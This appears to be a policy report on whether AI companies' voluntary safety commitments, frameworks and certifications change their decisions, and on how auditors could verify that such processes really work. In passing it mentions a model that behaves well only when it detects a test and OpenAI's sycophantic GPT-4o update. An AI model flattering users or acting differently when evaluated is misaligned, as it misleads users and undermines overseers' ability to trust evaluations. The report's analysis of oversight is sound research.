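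Even this assumes that some developers don't adopt the standard. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose to study Responsible Care partly because, in other concentrated industries, nearly all firms tend to join such programmes at the same time, which leaves no non-members for comparison. All six signatories of the White House accord joined on the same day. AI also has no equivalent of the official registers of injuries and toxic releases that made most of these studies possible. The incident reports that California and the EU now require could become one, but developers write them, and the Iranian study shows how reporting can change after certification.

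Another difference is that factories mostly knew how to prevent the injuries they targeted. A manager who paid more attention could put a guard on a machine or train workers to handle a chemical. Attention alone helps an AI developer less when nobody knows a reliable fix for the problem, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. The comparison with factories is much closer for familiar failures, such as a misconfigured test environment with live internet access.

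Most of these studies also measured results rather than culture, so they can't show whether a standard changed people's priorities or only their routines. Staff surveys can reveal more about that. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran cite a survey of crew at Transocean, the company that operated the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, from the weeks before the rig's well blew out in 2010. About 46% of those surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The EU code of practice suggests similar surveys for AI companies, but the accident at Deepwater Horizon happened even though the Transocean survey had already identified this fear.

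## Whether process commitments have changed AI developers

There are no official registers of harm for AI like those for factories, so studies of AI developers' promises mostly rely on what the companies publish about themselves. This makes it easy to confuse whether a company published what it promised, whether it did what it promised, and whether doing so changed a decision.

Suppose the coding-agent company promises that a risk officer will assess every release. It could publish this policy and never hold a review, or hold the review and release the agent exactly as planned. Even if the review leads to a two-week delay for tests on live databases, the engineers may have planned to run those tests anyway. The promise changed the company's behaviour only if the company wouldn't have delayed the release without it.

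### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple made the same commitments in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of weaknesses, protect model weights from theft, and report what their models can do.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies. A company earned a point only if its own public documents from before 2025 showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

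The 16 companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. All of them reported what their models can do, which they have commercial reasons to do anyway. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had given a trust and safety team enough resources or authority.

Some of these companies may have done more than they disclosed. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company has good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights. Other scores are too generous. The average for labelling AI-made audio and images was 92%, largely because companies that made no such models got full marks. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse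 harder to detect.

The seven companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 45%. Two extra months can hardly explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already matched the commitments more closely, which would be a selection effect. Inflection signed in July but scored only 37%, which supports this explanation. The other six July signatories all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments.

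Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment six months after making it, partly to show whether they did anything differently as a result. The 2023 commitments did not require such reports.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds for intolerable risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. By November 2025, eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

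Of the 12 companies that published frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs before the Seoul summit, so the promise made there can explain at most nine. The timing suggests it explains several of them. The signatories had agreed to publish by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all released frameworks or drafts that month. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, had not published frameworks either. This is the clearest sign that a voluntary process commitment changed what AI developers published.

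Laws have since added pressure on developers. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that five companies published fuller frameworks and links this to approaching legal deadlines in the US and EU.

### What the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying their peers.

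The frameworks were strongest on who decides whether to release a model and on what basis, with 10 of the 12 scoring at least 50%. They were weakest on finding risks that nobody has listed yet, with nine scoring zero and none above 10%. This weakens an argument made by supporters of process standards, that a management system can find dangers a fixed test would miss. A company might look for such dangers without promising to, but outsiders couldn't hold it to doing so.

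The written commitments to safety culture were also weak. Eight companies scored 10% or less for building awareness of risk among their staff. Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, because it made risk part of engineers' daily work and held regular safety drills. Anthropic scored 90% for protecting people who speak up, because it promised anonymous reporting, a policy against retaliation, and limits on contracts that could stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

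All these scores measure what a company wrote, so a company that drafts generous promises and ignores them would score higher than one with careful habits and a short policy. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

The Future of Life Institute uses a broader range of evidence. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and survey answers from five of the companies. No company scored above C+ overall.

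| Company | 2023 commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Written framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety frameworks (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B− |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C− |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | D |

The percentages in the first two columns aren't comparable. A company could earn a point by minimally meeting one of the loosely worded 2023 promises, while the 65 criteria describe what a mature high-risk industry would do. The last two columns agree fairly well, but that is partly because the institute grades frameworks under the same four headings as Stelling and colleagues.

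The institute also campaigns on AI, and two of its indicators reward companies for answering its own survey and for endorsing the 2025 statement against superintelligence that it organised. It can't verify what companies tell it, and it acknowledges that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. A developer with an excellent safety culture but few public documents could therefore get a poor grade.

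### From promise to practice

Evidence that companies did what they promised is much scarcer, and most of the known cases are failures. In its framework, xAI committed to sharing its evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of a model finished only after the model had been in broad use within the company. The testing could inform a decision about public release, but not the earlier decision to let staff use the model.

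Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests, had lasted eleven months before anyone noticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's account, links this gap to a higher rating for the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the gap promptly, but the company disclosed it in a report that its own policy requires. Outsiders might otherwise never have heard of it.

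This evidence overrepresents failures, because outsiders can notice a missing model card but rarely learn of an internal review that happened on time.

Certification could in principle provide better evidence. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a certifier accepted a company's management system, but there seems to be no published study of whether the standard has reduced incidents or changed release decisions at the companies that adopted it. Large AI companies have held certificates for about two years at most, so there is little to study.

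### A rule for researchers

Cihon proposed a safety checklist for individual researchers. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, introduced a similar requirement in 2020, when it made every paper include a statement of its broader impact on society. Authors could state that the requirement didn't apply to their work, and the organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

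Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all the papers the conference published that year. They examined how far authors engaged with the task and whether they were willing to discuss harms as well as benefits. Their main lessons were that such a rule needs the right incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of the statements and described how they varied, for example in how specifically and confidently authors wrote about consequences.

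In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. The checklist encouraged authors to discuss negative effects, and NeurIPS could now reject papers on ethical grounds. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) studied 231 statements written under the new rules, along with the public ethics reviews, to see whether authors thought they could do anything about the harms they described and who they expected to deal with those harms.

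NeurIPS showed that a process rule can make thousands of researchers write something about harm. But these studies analysed what authors wrote, so they can't show whether anyone changed an experiment. Such changes were unlikely because authors submitted the statement with a finished paper, whereas Cihon wanted researchers to complete his checklist before starting work. A researcher who realises at submission that her method could help a government track dissidents can still decide not to publish, but it is too late to choose a different project. The rule also applied to everyone at once, so there was no group of similar authors without it to compare them with.

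### Weaker promises

Barkett and colleagues suggested testing for drift by checking whether companies revise their frameworks in response to safety information or to competition. Nobody seems to have done this systematically, but Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two companies' frameworks.

xAI's draft of February 2025 included specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests, and in August it published a final framework without them. The final version was also weaker in other ways. For example, xAI had written that it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and now wrote only that it "may" do so. This sequence looks more like drift than learning, although xAI may have had reasons for the changes that it didn't publish.

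Google DeepMind's revision is harder to classify. Version 2.0 of its framework had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. Version 3.0 compares progress only with "historical rates". The company also stopped naming the internal councils that review risks, and allowed itself to justify releasing a model by arguing that it adds little risk beyond that of competitors' models. But the new version covers more dangers, including manipulation and misalignment, which suggests the company learned something.

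#### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic made the most prominent change. In earlier versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough, whatever its rivals did. Version 3, published in February 2026, replaced that promise with a commitment to consider a pause under conditions that depend partly on competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone if competitors were racing ahead.

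Competition best explains this decision, since Anthropic gave it as a reason and no law or incident required the change. In the earlier version, Anthropic had already reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had reached the same level of danger. Anthropic's position resembles the prisoner's dilemma that Cihon described, and nobody was enforcing its promise.

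Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, with publishing extensive reasons for dropping its pause pledge. The pledge was most useful in the situation that led Anthropic to drop it, though someone who trusts the company might prefer an honest retreat to a promise it would break under pressure. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pause pledges, and one of its reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

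### When a framework triggered safeguards

The same Anthropic policy had probably changed a decision the year before. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stricter protections that the policy reserved for more dangerous models. These included filters against requests for help with biological and other weapons, and better security for the model's weights. Anthropic took this precaution because its tests could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need the protections, though it hadn't established that the model was.

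The usual alternative explanations for this step are weak. SB 53 wasn't yet law, Anthropic didn't attribute the step to an accident, and competition was a reason not to add the filters, since they use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. Anthropic might have added some filters without a policy, but the policy had specified both the trigger and the response in advance.

Anthropic also narrowed the policy's security standard about a week before the release, so that the company no longer had to protect the weights against certain insiders who already had access to the systems that handle them. A critic could say that Anthropic weakened the standard just before having to meet it. The policy could still have made Anthropic add protections, even if Anthropic also changed the policy to make compliance easier.

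### OpenAI's over-agreeable model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its automated tests had looked good and a small group of users had seemed to like the update, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for excessive agreeableness, so it had only the testers' impressions as evidence against the update, and it went ahead with the release.

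The review process had produced the right warning, but the warning had not changed the decision. OpenAI then changed the process to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also planned an extra stage of testing with volunteers and promised to improve its automated product tests, which had failed too.

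The new rules clearly came from the incident, since OpenAI described them as lessons from it. It is harder to tell whether those rules have stopped a launch since. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, but by then it had also tightened its procedures after the Hugging Face incident, so the earlier rules may not have been the reason.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it began publishing regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed the part of the February 2026 report about AI systems automating research. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. METR (2026) later issued an updated review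 and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. If Anthropic did so, the review changed the report, but it may not have affected any decision about a model.

The next report led to a more serious disagreement. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that lets the company make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps by that point to make its models harder to steal and to monitor AI development within the company.

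In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's (2026) *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

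In November, METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The review was part of a larger investigation, in which METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that the speed-up as of October was about 2x, with a range of 1.3x to 3x. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

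METR could dispute Anthropic's claim because the threshold included a number. If Anthropic had written only "substantially accelerating from historical rates", as Google DeepMind now does, a figure of 1.97 would not have shown whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. But even with a number, the estimate was too uncertain to show this clearly.

Outsiders also have to take much of METR's judgement on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing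 details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current ones. METR's review may have prompted the admission, but McCandlish had already promised a company report on the subject within weeks. Securities law is another plausible cause, because a company can be sued for misleading investors about a known risk.

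### The delayed training run

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

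This is the most direct evidence of a changed decision, because a company stopped something it had planned to do. The sequence of events is also consistent with a process having caused the change. METR estimated the speed-up, and Anthropic accepted that it had met its threshold, then delayed training partly to improve the kind of security the threshold calls for.

But written commitments don't easily explain the delay. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had removed its promise to pause unilaterally, and it then slowed down without one. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and on 12 September, nearly two months before METR published, he had already called for the industry to slow down. Competition would normally discourage a delay. Public pressure may have contributed, since the Center for AI Safety's statement criticising Anthropic had appeared 12 days before. The most likely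 explanation is that Anthropic's leaders chose to delay, and that the company's risk process informed their choice but didn't compel it.

The effect may also be small. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of its length. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can still make progress before the large training run begins.

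### An alleged breach of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour for any model with that rating, and said OpenAI had not applied them.

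OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also act on its own for long periods, admitted that the wording was ambiguous, and said it would clarify it. A campaign group's allegation doesn't establish a breach, and Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

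Before 2026, a critic who found a gap between OpenAI's framework and its conduct could only complain. Under the law, the same gap could now lead to a penalty, which gives a company a reason either to follow its framework more closely or to promise less. In this case, OpenAI promised to change the wording of its framework.

### The missing comparison group

No study seems to have compared AI developers that adopted a process commitment with similar developers that didn't, both before and after adoption. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed commitments, and Stelling and colleagues scored only those that had published a framework. Explanations of individual decisions rely on timing and on companies' own accounts of their motives.

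Comparing xAI and Meta reveals little about how signing the EU code of practice affects a company's safety. xAI signed the code's safety chapter and Meta did not. Between the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 and summer 2026 indexes, xAI's overall grade fell from a D to an F and Meta's rose from a D to a D+. But these are only two companies, and EU law imposes the underlying duties on both. For the first time since the first edition, xAI also didn't answer the institute's survey, so part of its fall may reflect what it chose not to disclose.

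## Whether auditors can tell a working process from a written one

Unlike researchers who rely on what AI companies publish, auditors can read internal records and question staff. But they arrive after a review is done, so they have to judge it from the records it left and from what people remember.

### How an audit runs

Certifiers of management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which splits a first audit into two stages. In stage 1, auditors read the company's policies and procedures, check the scope, and decide whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they check whether people follow the procedures by interviewing managers and staff, watching some of the work, and examining a sample of records.

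Auditors record each failure to meet a requirement as a nonconformity. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the system works, and the company has to correct it before it can get a certificate. For a minor one, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. Someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision on certification. The certificate usually lasts three years, and auditors return for a shorter surveillance visit about once a year.

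Sampling can miss a good deal. Suppose the coding-agent company made 40 releases in a year, four of them without the risk officer's signature, and an auditor checks eight records at random. He misses the problem if all four unsigned releases are among the 32 he doesn't check:

(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.39

So the auditor has a 61% chance of finding at least one. A larger sample would raise that chance, but no sample of signatures would show whether the officer had read what she signed.

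Most countries have a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, that checks certifiers by reviewing their procedures and sending assessors to watch some of their audits. Anthropic's certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, for example, was Schellman, an American audit firm accredited by the US body ANAB.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. Accreditation bodies can use it to judge whether a certifier's staff are competent. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that specific criteria are necessary because the market is new. Amazon and Anthropic were certified before the standard came out, so their first auditors worked without it.

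The final draft from ISO (2025) bars a certifier from advising its certification clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. The certifier also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "assessment". During an audit, it may point out an opportunity for improvement but may not recommend a specific solution.

Auditors must understand AI methods, the related law and the client's business, though a certifier can send a team whose members cover these between them. Audit time depends partly on how many people work on the AI systems. The certifier must have insurance or similar cover in proportion to its clients' turnover, which could be expensive for a firm that certifies a frontier developer.

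These rules deal with auditors who know too little or would be checking their own advice. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, an arrangement that ISO/IEC 17021-1 describes as a potential threat to impartiality.

### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of what happens when this arrangement changes. The test was run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions.

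The existing system had many of the usual safeguards. Audit teams needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three consecutive years. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

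The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system, and the rest had a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
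4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a type of air pollution. The engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

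Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just below the limit.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so it is unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest auditors.

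About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new system was also 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary) lower than at the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. Capping a few extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above those limits.

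Because the four changes came as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues think that some of the changes wouldn't work alone. Without random assignment, for example, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still attract clients.

The repeat measurements are the hardest part to copy in a process audit. A second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later, but a second auditor checking whether the risk officer read an assessment in March can only read the same files and question the same people, who by then have had practice answering.

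### What makes auditors report more faults

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supplied multinational companies. The auditors checked whether the factories followed the companies' codes of conduct, which is closer to a process audit than measuring smoke is. They found an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They reported 4% fewer if someone on the team had audited the factory before. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses in audit skills reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Mixed-gender and all-female teams reported 6% to 7% more violations than all-male teams. Surprise visits turned up slightly more violations, but the difference was not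 statistically significant.

The study counts what auditors reported, and nobody checked what they had missed. But Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory, and the audit firm assigned staff mainly by language and availability, so differences between factories probably don't explain the results. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) concludes that organisations shouldn't pay their own auditors and that companies should rotate them.

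An 8% difference is small compared with the 80% in Gujarat. One possible reason is that buyers nearly always decided who would pay, so a factory that paid for its audit usually couldn't shop for a lenient auditor. The power to choose the auditor may matter more than who pays.

### Whether surveys can measure culture

An auditor who wants to know about culture can ask the staff. Researchers have done this for decades with surveys of "safety climate", meaning employees' perceptions of how their organisation handles safety. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) and *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) each combined the results of many studies and found that workplaces with better scores had fewer injuries. The average correlation for whole groups of workers was −0.39 in the first and −0.24 in the second, where 0 would mean no link and −1 a perfect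 one.

Correlations of this size are useful to researchers but don't help much in judging a single company. If scores and injury rates both follow a bell curve, a company in the worse half for climate would have a 50% chance of being in the worse half for injuries if there were no correlation. That chance rises to about 58% with a correlation of −0.24 and about 63% with −0.39.

Injuries also affect safety climate scores. Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted a group's score better than the score predicted future injuries, presumably because people think less of their managers after an accident. A low score may therefore be better evidence of past accidents than of future ones. An earlier analysis found the opposite pattern, but it mixed individuals' scores with those of whole groups.

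Some surveys exaggerate the link between safety culture and injuries by asking how dangerous the work is, which isn't a question about culture. Underreporting of injuries can also distort the link. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear punishment. A company with a bad culture could therefore record few injuries. Of the things these surveys measure, employees' view of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries most reliably.

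#### Nuclear plants

The most relevant study for AI may be Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. Its authors worked for the US nuclear regulator and for INPO, the industry's inspection body. They surveyed 2,876 people at 63 sites and compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance, in the same year and the next. Five of them show how mixed the results were:

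| Measure | Correlation, same year | Correlation, next year |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Safety complaints to the regulator | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Accidents that injured staff | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

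Overall scores were significantly correlated with six of the 11 measures in the same year and seven the next, but only three were significant in both years. The researchers tested more than 200 correlations, including those for separate parts of the survey, so some of the significant ones are probably due to chance. The study also can't show whether culture prevents a meltdown, because none occurred.

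The wording of a question greatly affected how informative the answers were. Staff almost unanimously agreed that raising safety concerns was their personal responsibility, with an average of 6.5 out of 7, and their answers predicted little. But sites that scored badly on questions about whether people promptly identified and reported problems tended to have more complaints to the regulator, with correlations of −0.41 that year and −0.48 the next. An auditor probably learns more by asking what happened the last time someone objected than by asking whether objecting is important.

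*Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power* found that, at one nuclear plant, a specialised safety-culture scale did not distinguish between groups of staff that should have differed. In *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process*, Carroll suggests using a survey to begin an inquiry. He describes a department at another nuclear plant that used its results this way after an apparent problem with its safety culture. If a regulator set a pass mark for the score, managers would have a reason to coach their staff on how to answer.

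#### Evidence from AI companies

Outsiders have less evidence to judge by at AI companies. METR interviewed Anthropic's staff about the pace of research, not safety culture. The Future of Life Institute sends its questionnaire to companies, so managers can decide what to say. The staff surveys in the EU code are optional.

Complaints from staff could become a useful source of evidence. In the nuclear industry, anyone can report a concern to the regulator, and researchers can count the reports for each site. Under California's SB 53, staff can report to the state's Attorney General as well as within the company. The Attorney General must produce a yearly summary of these reports from 2027, but anonymous totals won't show which company has a problem.

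The nuclear study would be difficult to copy because it covered 63 sites. Among the six companies that signed the White House accord, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.81 to be statistically significant. Comparing teams within one company is more realistic, if the company allows it.

### Auditing the risk officer

To check that the coding-agent company's risk officer signed an assessment before every release, an auditor could start with the log of the servers that deliver the agent to customers. If he started with the folder of assessments, he would miss any release that went out without one.

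The auditor picks eight releases, some at random and some from weeks when a rival had just launched a product. For each one, he checks that the officer signed the assessment before the release, then looks at how the document changed. In one case, the officer opened a 30-page assessment at 4:02 pm and signed it at 4:05. She may have read a draft earlier, so he asks her whether she did.

The auditor interviews the officer, the product manager and an engineer separately, and asks each what worried them most about the release. If the file lists customers running the agent unattended as the officer's main concern, but she doesn't remember this and the engineer never heard about it, someone else probably wrote the assessment.

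| Evidence | Cost to fake | How a company could fake it | What the auditor can compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signed form | Low | Sign it unread | The document's reading and editing history |
| Training records | Low | Have staff click through the slides | What staff say they would do in a specific case |
| A release delayed or refused | High | Announce a date it never meant to keep | Contracts and marketing plans from before the delay |
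| Dissent recorded before the decision | Fairly high | Write a token objection | Time stamps that managers can't edit, and what changed afterwards |
| Staff accounts that match the file | High | Coach every witness | Separate interviews, including with people who have left |

A company with a working process can produce hard-to-fake evidence in the course of its normal work, but a company whose process exists only on paper has to lose money or coordinate a lie to produce the same evidence.

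An example with invented numbers shows how much the type of evidence matters. Suppose an auditor starts with a 50% estimate that a company's process works. Signed forms turn up at 99% of companies with a working process and 95% of those with only a written one, so finding them raises his estimate to just 51%. In any year, 60% of companies with a working process delay a release because of an objection, compared with 5% of the others. Starting again from 50%, his estimate rises to 92% if he finds such a delay in the past year. If he finds none, it falls to 30%, which is still far from proof that the process exists only on paper.

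The auditor could also look at what happened to the people who objected. Kroll and colleagues want organisations to reward "curmudgeons", people who criticise relentlessly. If an engineer had lost her project within months of delaying a launch, her colleagues would have noticed.

Planting a fault is a more direct check. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which a monitor's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. The coding-agent company's board could let an auditor put a false test result into each of five assessments during the year. An officer who reads only half of her assessments, and spots the fault whenever she reads one, has about a 3% chance of catching all five. This comes closest to Gujarat's repeat measurements, because it tests the review itself instead of its records. Someone would have to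 make sure that no release went ahead on the false result. An officer who expected planted faults might also read more carefully, which would be a benefit.

### AI auditors in late 2026

Several kinds of outsider now check AI developers, with very different degrees of independence. The last row shows the Gujarat reform for comparison.

| Auditor | Who chooses | Who pays | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
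| ISO/IEC 42001 certifier | The company | The company | Staff and records within the certificate's scope |
| METR, reviewing Anthropic | Anthropic and METR by agreement | METR has said it takes no fees from AI companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits | Internal data and staff, with heavy redactions in what it publishes |
| Auditor under the White House accord | The company | The company | Not specified |
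| Gujarat auditor after the reform | Researchers, at random | A central fund | The plant itself, with 20% of readings repeated |

The six companies in the accord have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. Those auditors will be in much the same position as Gujarat's were before the reform, but they won't have to meet the qualifications or limits on repeat work that Gujarat required. They may still do honest work, since a well-known firm has a reputation to lose. But Gujarat's auditors risked losing their licences, and their reports were still inaccurate.

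National Law Review notes that the accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Regulators could then set minimum rules for auditors' independence, methods and reporting.

### Proposals for more independent audits

Manheim and colleagues borrow from several industries in their proposal for an AI audit standards board. Financial auditors get broad access to a company's internal records and keep them confidential, so an AI auditor could see trade secrets without publishing them. US drug inspectors publish their results. Aviation assessors ask employees how they perceive their company's safety culture. The proposed AI audits would first examine a company's structure, governance and commitments, then follow a model from data collection to use.

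Another proposal is that, before training a model, developers write down what they expect it to be able to do. Auditors could then compare the prediction with the result. A company that repeatedly failed to foresee its models' abilities would have a weak risk process, however good its files looked. A prediction is hard to fake if an outsider holds a dated copy, but a company could make it so vague that it could hardly be wrong.

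Setting up a board to oversee auditors doesn't by itself change who pays them. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the US created a non-profit board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them, though companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to have to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

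Copying more of the Gujarat reform would mean having AI companies pay into a common fund and a board or regulator assign the auditors. But few organisations can audit a frontier developer, and if only three were competent, random assignment would keep sending the same people back. Rotation also takes time, because a new team may need weeks to understand a company's systems. Short and colleagues found that more experienced auditors reported more violations, so it would make sense to rotate auditors between companies while keeping them in the profession.

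Confidentiality is a more serious objection. Each auditor could leak a method for building more capable models, and having a second team repeat the work doubles the number of people who could. Auditors could work on the company's premises and take nothing away, which protects the secrets but leaves the public relying on their conclusions.

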